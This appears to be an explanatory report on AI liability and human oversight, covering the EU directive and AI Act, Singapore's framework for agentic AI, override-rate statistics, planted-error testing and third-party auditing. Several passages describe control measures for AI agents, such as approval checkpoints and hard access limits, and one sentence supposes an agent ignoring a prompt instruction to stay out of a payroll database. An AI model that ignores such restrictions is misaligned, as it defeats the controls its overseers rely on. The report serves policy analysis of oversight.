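EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market from that date, and products already on sale stay under the old rules. The original text would have left out products launched on 9 December itself, but the EU corrected it in May.

Many countries were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Germany finished in October, when its parliament passed a law that covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament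 on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

The delay matters to anyone harmed in a country that is late putting the directive into national law, because an individual generally can't sue a company directly under an EU directive. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, to make claims based on fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her reply doesn't fully answer the concern, because the AI Act sets duties for companies and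 lets authorities fine them, but a fine doesn't compensate the person who suffered the loss.

### When blame lands on the nearest person

Blame for an automated system's mistakes can unfairly fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

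One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those. Elish argues that the automation deserved more attention, because it had left pilots with little practice at manual flying and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

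A common reply is that whoever has the power to prevent harm should be liable for it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for a version of this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This is consistent with Elish's argument, because both would spare an operator who had no real control. But it does mean that the remedy is to hold the right party accountable rather than to give up on accountability.

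In *Moffatt*, no employee stood between the chatbot and the customer, so the nearest person was Moffatt. The airline's argument about the link would have made Moffatt the crumple zone. Calabresi's test supports the tribunal's answer. If 1,000 passengers a year ask about bereavement fares and each spends two minutes comparing the reply with the web page, they spend about 33 hours in total. An airline employee could make the comparison once and correct the chatbot for all of them.

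The Deloitte case is less clear. The firm repaid the money and its chief executive apologised, so the public blame didn't fall on junior staff. But the chief executive attributed the errors to a failure to follow the proper processes, and said that "appropriate actions are underway" under internal policies. The apology didn't specify whether those actions concerned the people who had done the checking or the firm's decision to let AI tools complete citations, so outsiders can't tell whether individuals took the blame inside the firm.

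Those people had some control, since looking up a book takes about a minute. Whether they deserve blame depends on how much time they had and how many references they had to check. The firm had more control, because it could have banned the use of AI tools to complete citations or required a second person to look up every source. OpenAI could have made its models less likely to invent books, but it couldn't see what was in this report.

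Elish's objection is more convincing for the coding agents' permission prompts. Professional testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. If an agent destroys a customer's data after a programmer has clicked "approve", the click makes the programmer look responsible, even though most people would have missed the danger too. A company that knows this and still relies on the prompt is better able than the programmer to prevent the harm.

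The EU directive partly follows the same logic. If defective screening software gives a woman's mammogram a low score and the radiologist then misses the cancer, the radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the woman. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Manufacturers will probably argue that users who didn't check the output were at fault, and the directive doesn't settle when failing to check counts as fault.

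### Whether being answerable makes people check

Part of the case for accountability is that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), supports this. Participants did simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from following the computer too readily. The experiment is old, and its aid gave simple prompts instead of fluent answers.

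Accountability doesn't always have this effect. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed and interested in how they reached the decision. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have already done. An organisation that wants more checking should tell reviewers at the start that somebody will ask how they checked.

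A more recent study, *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026), draws on 2023 interviews about ordinary work with generative AI. The interviewees were 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools. The interviewees found drafting fairly easy. The harder part, which the researchers call "release work", was making a draft defensible enough to send to a client. It took three forms: checking the draft against the standards of the field, finding real sources when the AI's references failed, and refusing to delegate some tasks to AI at all.

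Much of the other work arose because the tools were poorly suited to local conditions. They got local institutions wrong, handled local languages and accents badly, and produced unconvincing images of African people and places. Workers rewrote the output, substituted local sources, tried another tool, or gave up when the draft wasn't worth repairing. The time they reported saving therefore depended on work that a count of finished drafts would not include.

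In small firms like these, the person who uses the tool often also deals with the client and suffers if the work is bad. That fits the idea that being answerable for work leads people to check it. Interviews are a good way to find out what people check and why, but they can't establish that answerability was the cause here, because the study had no comparison group of workers whose drafts went to nobody. They also can't show how often people checked or how many errors they caught, since people may describe themselves as more careful than they are, especially to a researcher. Abdulhamid and colleagues don't claim that these businesses are representative, and the tools have changed a great deal since 2023.

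It also matters that the workers wanted a defensible draft, which isn't always a correct one. A worker has good reason to find a source for a figure that a client might question, but much less reason to look for omissions, which the client may never notice.

Deloitte had most of the incentives that should produce careful checking, including a paying client, a contract with quality standards and a reputation to protect. Its staff still missed references that an academic recognised as false. A client therefore can't infer from these incentives that anyone has looked up the references. One failure doesn't show that the incentives are useless, though, since nobody counts the errors they prevent.

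## How the EU and Singapore write human oversight into rules

When incentives aren't enough to make an organisation check its AI output, governments can require it to have a competent person oversee the tool. The European Union does this in its AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents addresses many of the same issues. Both texts warn of automation bias, but an organisation could follow either one without measuring how many mistakes its overseers catch.

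### What the EU Act requires

The Act's oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The office manager's chatbot is neither, so these rules don't cover it.

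Under the official text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the main duty falls on the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. It has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
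- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The supplier only has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and nobody has to show that the overseers resist it. A warning in the manual and a training video might be enough to comply. Earlier studies of warnings and training give little reason to expect either to help much.

The power to override has a similar weakness, because a recruiter will overrule the software only if they suspect it is wrong. Pressing a stop button also doesn't retract the 300 rejection letters an agent has already emailed.

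Article 14 is stricter about remote identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. But two people who look at the same blurred image next to the same confidence score will tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure could be as high as 20%. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, border control, migration and asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

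Overseers also need to know how often the system is wrong. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier's instructions to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, how that accuracy is measured, and any known circumstances that could affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people.

Suppose recruitment software agrees with experienced recruiters on 95% of applicants, but on only 80% of those with unusual careers. An employer who knows both figures can have a recruiter read every application from someone with an unusual career in full. But Article 13 doesn't require a figure for how well people and software perform together, like those from the Swedish screening trial, so an employer could know how accurate its software is without knowing how well its recruiters use it.

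The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", give them the support they need, follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. For the uses listed in Annex III, it must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

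*Judges-in-the-loop?* considers courts that make judges responsible for reviewing each output of their software and deciding whether to follow it. As overseers, judges have ample authority to overrule the software, but they may be no better than anyone else at telling when its output is wrong.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. A breast screening programme would need to keep them much longer, since a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Even a complete log of approvals may not be very informative. A post on a European Commission discussion site, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. To judge that decision six months later, the hospital would need a record of what the doctor saw, including the confidence score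 and the model version.

### When the EU rules apply

None of these duties is in force yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 along with the other main rules on high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

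The official reasons are that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries were slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

If a system is on the market before its compliance date, the rules don't apply until its design changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new units of the same model. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then delay redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

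The amendments also weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Suppliers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They now must take measures to support this understanding, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

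### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore's framework is already in use, although nobody has to follow it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's media and communications industries, published version 1.0 in January 2026. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four dimensions, and each has a rough counterpart in the EU articles:

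| Dimension | What the organisation does | Closest EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Chooses suitable tasks and limits the agent's tools, data and permissions | Oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy (Article 14) |
| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Allocates responsibilities and sets points where a person must approve | Competent overseers with authority (Article 26) |
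| Implement technical controls and processes | Tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it | Monitoring and logs (Article 26) |
| Enable end-user responsibility | Tells users what the agent can do and trains them, while keeping up their own skills | Information on accuracy and limits (Article 13) |

The Act specifies in advance which systems are high-risk, whereas IMDA leaves each organisation to assess its own systems. IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, which correspond to p and L in the rule for when a check is worth doing. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. Impact rises with the sensitivity of the data, the range of actions open to the agent and how hard those actions are to undo.

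Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, argues against fixed categories because the same system can be harmless in one setting and need close oversight in another, and because suppliers keep changing systems after approval. Engin proposes rating each use on continuous scales of authority, autonomy and accountability, but acknowledges that categories are clearer to apply and that the scales have not been tested over the long term. Self-assessment is also a problem because a company has an incentive to rate its own risk as low.

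### Where a person has to approve

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything that agents do at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at selected checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
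- anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Requiring approval before an action suits agents better than a stop button, because the person decides before a payment or message goes out. Reviewers should also pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them, since people quickly tire of approving a coding agent's routine actions. IMDA advises keeping requests short and making the risk clear, and suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could be required to write down their reasons. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

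One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. It reads files without approval but needs permission to edit them or run commands. When it proposes a complicated command, the user also gets a plain-language explanation, for instance that the command copies a database without changing it. This helps programmers who would otherwise approve something they don't understand. But they then rely on the explanation, and if the agent is wrong about what the command does, the explanation may contain the same mistake.

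Another example is X0PA, which sells AI agents for recruitment. Recruiters and hiring managers remain responsible for shortlisting and final selection, and X0PA trains them to expect errors when candidates have unusual careers. In the EU this product would normally count as high-risk, so from December 2027 employers would be legally required to do much of what X0PA's customers now do voluntarily.

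### Limits and identities for agents

Approval works only if the reviewer notices the problem, so IMDA also advises limiting what an agent can do. It prefers building these limits into the surrounding software to writing them as instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent might ignore an instruction to stay out of the payroll database, but it can't open the database if it has no access.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies this to the agent that runs its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. If the payroll is $500,000 and the maximum is $525,000, the hardware would block a $5 million payment caused by an extra zero, even if nobody noticed the mistake. An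 extra $20,000 for one employee would still be under the maximum. Such a cap limits L, the size of the loss, but somebody still has to find the smaller errors.

To make agents traceable, IMDA recommends giving each one its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link that identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or on someone's behalf. It should also keep all identities in a central register. An agent's permissions should cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or session, and not pass to other agents. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

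Suppose a finance manager has an agent pay invoices, and that agent starts a second one to update suppliers' bank details. If both agents use the manager's login, a change to an account number will be recorded as the manager's, even though an agent made it. Giving each agent its own identity makes it possible to record which agent made the change and for whom.

A separate identity doesn't establish who is accountable for the change. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so linking one agent to another is useful only if the chain ends with a person or an organisation. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle agents well when they serve several people with different permissions or create further agents.

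### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

IMDA's most detailed example of matching oversight to risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells AI automation. Dayos replaced its own IT help system with an agent that reads every request, or ticket, from its staff. It first scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type of ticket in one of three tiers:

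| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms, with later audits of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, updates to live software | Nothing, because people do the work |

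The rule for when a check is worth its cost helps explain why there are three tiers. In this invented example, a review costs $10 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of mistakes:

| Task | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Loss prevented by review | Expected loss after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1% | $20 | $0.16 | $0.04 |
| Accounting change | 5% | $2,000 | $80 | $20 |
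| Update to live software | 5% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Reviewing a password reset costs far more than it saves. Reviewing an accounting change is clearly worthwhile, and if the agent saves an engineer an hour's work worth $60, the company still saves money after paying for the review and the remaining mistakes. Reviewing the software update prevents even more damage but leaves an expected loss of $1,000, far more than the hour is worth. It is better for an engineer to do the update, unless engineers make the same mistake nearly as often as the agent with a reviewer.

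Dayos's three questions cover severity, reversibility and the practicality of review, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. Password resets would stay in the first tier even if a new version of the model got ten times as many of them wrong. The audits might reveal the change, depending on how many tickets the auditor reads. Suppose the agent handles 600 first-tier tickets between audits and gets six wrong. An auditor who reads 50 of them at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the six. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read nearly 240.

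Reversibility is also hard to judge. Dayos treats every first-tier action as reversible, including access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't make someone forget a confidential file. The user's confirmation doesn't protect against such mistakes, because someone who received too much access has little reason to complain, and an impostor who asked for a password reset will confirm it. Dayos puts "permission modifications" in the third tier, yet granting an access request often means changing a permission. A company that copies this scheme would have to distinguish carefully between the two.

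The example reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year on licences. It gives no error rates for any tier, so it shows how a company can organise oversight but not how well the oversight works.

### Why the override rate can mislead

Organisations that require approvals need to know whether reviewers are paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

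Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are wrong. One reviewer finds all 10. Another rejects 10 actions at random without reading anything, and a third approves everything:

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions rejected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong actions stopped | 10 | 0.1 on average | 0 |
| Correct actions blocked | 0 | 9.9 on average | 0 |

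The perfect reviewer and the random reviewer have the same override rate, although the random one has about a 90% chance of stopping no wrong actions. Response times may not distinguish them either, because the random reviewer can leave each request open while answering email, and an expert may need only two seconds to recognise a routine action. Reviewers who know that managers are watching these figures also have a reason to reject a few actions and wait a little before approving the rest.

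A falling override rate can mean that the agent has improved. If its mistakes fall from 10 to 1 per 1,000 actions, a perfect reviewer's override rate drops from 1% to 0.1%.

The override rate is more useful when the organisation knows the agent's error rate from separate tests. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers reject 1% of its actions, they catch at most a fifth of the mistakes, and could be catching far fewer.

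An auditor could expose the random reviewer by checking the 10 rejected actions, nearly all of which would turn out to be correct. The same check wouldn't expose a reviewer who rejects the 10 most obvious mistakes and misses 30 subtle ones, because all 10 rejections would be justified. To find out what share of mistakes a reviewer catches, someone has to either recheck a large number of approved actions or plant known mistakes.

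Planting fake mistakes usually takes less effort. If the organisation adds 20 harmless ones to the 1,000 actions, the perfect reviewer stops all 20, while someone who rejects 1% of actions at random stops 0.2 on average. Even 20 out of 20 doesn't prove that a reviewer is perfect, since a person who catches only 86% of such mistakes would get that score about one time in twenty. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Anthropic used the same method in its test with dangerous commands.

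In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work and that requests reach a person. It does not go as far as recommending planting mistakes later, during ordinary work, which would also test whether the person reads the requests.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad tools

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested that they can't. The policies also lend legitimacy to faulty tools. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision,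 and the agency and its supplier can blame the official when something goes wrong.

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly flags 100 claims for fraud, and its officials catch 20 of the mistakes. Without the software, those 100 people might never have come under suspicion. If the law allowed the purchase only because it treats human review as a safeguard, that rule has left the other 80 people worse off.

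The EU doesn't rely on overseers alone, which answers part of Green's criticism. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. A deployer must suspend a system it has reason to consider dangerous, and a supplier can't excuse a missing accuracy figure by pointing to a human reviewer. But these rules don't establish that overseers will catch what the other safeguards miss.

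People are also worse at some kinds of oversight than others. The Swedish trial's results justified relying on radiologists who work with AI, whereas a law that only requires a radiologist to be present would not have shown how well the two work together. This fits Green's proposal, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review their case before they could adopt the algorithm.

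Oversight also depends on working conditions. Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Green, quoted in Hindi's *Green* (2025). The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A recruiter given eight hours to review 480 applications has one minute for each. Even if the recruiter is competent, trained and free to reject any ranking, one minute may not be enough to find a reason to reject it.

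### Why automation bias is hard to prove

The EU's AI Act brings "automation bias", a term from psychology, into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the problems this creates for enforcement in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An overseer who accepts a wrong output may have been influenced by automation bias, but may also have been short of time, made the same mistake independently, or reasonably relied on a tool that is nearly always right. To prove bias in a single case, a court would need to know what the overseer would have decided without the AI.

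An experiment can estimate this for a group. Suppose 100 recruiters assess the same well-qualified applicant. Fifty see only the application, and 10 of them reject the applicant. The other 50 also see a wrongly low score, and 30 of them reject the applicant. The score probably caused about 20 of those 30 rejections, but nobody can tell which 20. An applicant rejected by one of the 30 could argue that the score more likely than not caused the rejection. Real applicants will rarely have such an experiment to cite.

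Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. It requires the supplier to enable awareness of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use the system. The University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, which describes a research project led by Ruschemeier, notes that the risk rises in jobs where people regularly make many similar decisions. The supplier can make a doubtful score easier to notice, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter handles in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

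A defender of the Act could reply that a supplier can provide awareness and an authority can check it by reading the instructions and looking at the training, whereas no company could guarantee that its overseers are free of bias. But a regulator could require the employer to show how often its recruiters catch planted errors under their normal workload, and act if the share is too low, without having to prove why they missed the rest.

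Laux and Ruschemeier suggest introducing such requirements through harmonised standards, without rewriting the Act. The standards would refer to current research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and deployers to account. European standards bodies write these technical documents, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. A standard on oversight could specify how many errors to plant, how realistic they must be and what share the overseers have to catch. Researchers would also have to establish what share is achievable for each kind of work, and the standards bodies would have to publish in good time before December 2027; late standards have already helped to delay the Act.

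## Outside auditors: the UK plan and the White House Accord

Few users can find out how good an AI tool is, though an employer can plant errors to find out how well its own recruiters check one. The office manager with the forty-page contract would need about 750 contracts with known notice periods to measure a 2% error rate to within one percentage point. Establishing those periods at $50 a reading would cost $37,500, while the subscription costs $10,000 a year. It makes far more sense for one competent tester to do the work once and for every customer to use the result, but customers then have to decide whether to trust the tester.

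### The chain of assurance

Assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. When an outsider provides it, a customer's trust depends on four things:

1. a claim about the system, such as "this chatbot reads notice periods correctly in 98% of contracts";
2. evidence for the claim, such as the chatbot's answers on 750 contracts;
3. an assessor, who judges whether the evidence supports the claim;
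4. someone who vouches for the assessor, such as a public body that inspects testing firms.

A fault in any of them can mislead the customer. The claim may cover only simple contracts, the supplier may have chosen the 750 that suit its product, or the assessor may be careless or keen to please. A computer-checked proof requires much less trust, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. Outsiders usually can't rerun an AI company's tests, so they need a reason to believe the assessor.

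An invented example shows how much depends on that. Suppose 100 chatbots claim 98% accuracy and 70 of them achieve it:

| | Careful auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, of the 70 that meet the claim | 67 | 70 |
| Passes, of the 30 that fall short | 3 | 24 |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 96% | 74% |

A customer who picks a chatbot without looking at any audit has a 70% chance of getting a good one. A pass from the lenient auditor raises that to only 74%. Both auditors issue the same kind of report, so the customer can't tell which one is lenient without help from someone who has checked their work.

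### Audit, certification and accreditation

People use several of the words in this field loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), from a US non-profit that works on digital rights, warns that terms such as auditing, evaluation and assurance may lose their meaning because people use them interchangeably. Three of them are worth keeping apart:

| Term | What happens | What the customer gets |
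|---|---|---|
| Audit | An assessor examines a system or an organisation against some criteria | A report of findings |
| Certification | A certifier confirms that a product, process, organisation or person meets a published standard | A certificate |
| Accreditation | A recognised body confirms that a testing, inspection or certification firm is competent, impartial and consistent | A reason to believe the firm's reports or certificates |

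ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Certifiers can certify companies that meet it, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for the certifiers. But the certificate covers management practices, such as whether the company assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them. A company could earn it and still sell a chatbot that misreads 8% of amended contracts, provided it had a sound procedure for dealing with such problems.

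### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

Britain has 524 AI assurance companies with about 12,500 workers, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025. Independent assessors are only a small part of this industry, and the roadmap lists four obstacles to their growth.

The most serious obstacle is that customers can't easily tell good assurance from bad, because technical standards are still developing and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Skills are another obstacle, since an assessor may need to know machine learning, law and the customer's industry, and there is no clear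 route into the work. Assessors also struggle to get information from the firms they assess, which worry about trade secrets and security. Finally, there is little money or shared research to develop the testing methods needed to keep up with AI models.

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | Who or what gets recognition | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
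| Professionalisation | Individual assessors, through certificates or a register | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | It needs training courses and an agreed scope for the profession |
| Process certification | A method, such as a test for bias | Different firms' services become more consistent | Best practice is still changing, and certification is slow and costly |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | Recognition by a respected national body | Few suitable standards exist |

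The government chose professionalisation for the near term because the market isn't mature enough for the other two. A certificate for a method could suggest that experts agree on the method when they don't. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under one long-established cybersecurity scheme, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government thinks it may be too early even to make individual assessors a regulated profession, so it started with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need.

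The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published the discussion paper *Going pro?* in 2025, two months before the roadmap. The paper explains that professionalising a field usually involves training or certification, and can also involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. All of these help with incompetence, but they do less about a competent assessor who has a reason to reach the answer the client wants.

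Progress since then has been slow. The consortium that is supposed to prepare the profession launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its first-year tasks, listed in techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), are to write the code of ethics, describe the skills and work out what information assessors need from clients. A certification scheme would come later and probably start with auditors. The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, acknowledges that customers want assurance but that the profession that could credibly provide it doesn't exist yet.

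### What the White House Accord promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence directly with leading technology companies that build the most powerful models. The accord is voluntary, although Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. It has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

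The Accord itself set no dates. In early December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an auditor from outside, and made public a dated plan for its technical controls |
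| 31 January 2027 | Adopted its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping its promises |

An auditor normally compares what a company does with an existing standard, but these companies may hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards. The standards are also internal, so each company could set itself an easy one and pass. An auditor hired early may even help write the standard, and would then have to judge its own work.

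The Accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan points out, and none of the five commitments is to publish the auditor's report. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a system in which each company's board would independently review the auditors' findings, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He called the Accord "a start". Basu (2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

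The Accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). One company could therefore keep its promise by giving a team of specialists three months with an unreleased model, and another could keep the same promise by paying a consultancy to read its safety policy for a week.

Even so, the dates improve on the September text. By January, anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

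### State and federal proposals

Several American states and organisations want to go further. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), sorts the proposals into five kinds:

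- independent audits of particular uses of AI, such as hiring;
- a market of independent verification organisations, which certify that models meet specific claims or requirements;
- a single independent or semi-independent body that does the testing;
- a government body that assesses and approves systems before release;
- outside assessors who work inside AI companies.

Assessment arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the assessor and how much the assessor can see. In a market of competing firms, a developer could choose the most lenient one unless the law prevents it. A single body or a government office removes that choice, but one weak test would then affect every product. Assessors inside a company should see the most, but they may come to share the developers' views after working alongside them for years.

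California has chosen to rely on a market of private auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* identifies three states that have prepared the way for audits of the most advanced models. The coalition, an advocacy group, expects the auditors to work like accounting firms. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because companies choose and pay their accounting firms too.

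Massachusetts could go further by making tests compulsory. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate passed a provision in July 2026 that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The provision is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no similar provision. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill lapses if they don't agree by 5 January.

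At the federal level, OpenAI has proposed a framework that includes outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the framework presents its duties as a list when they form a sequence, and that the audits depend on earlier steps it doesn't spell out. The objection applies widely, because a law can require an audit from next year but can't ensure that a reliable test will exist by then for, say, whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

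### Access and method

An honest auditor can only report on what the client lets them see. The UK roadmap describes a range from documents alone to "white box" access, meaning access to the inner workings of the system. The chatbot shows what each level is good for:

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the supplier has a testing procedure | Whether the chatbot reads contracts correctly |
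| The working chatbot | How often it misreads a sample of contracts | Whether the supplier trained it on those same contracts |
| Training data and inner workings | Whether the test was fair, and sometimes why errors occur | Problems that no one has thought to look for |

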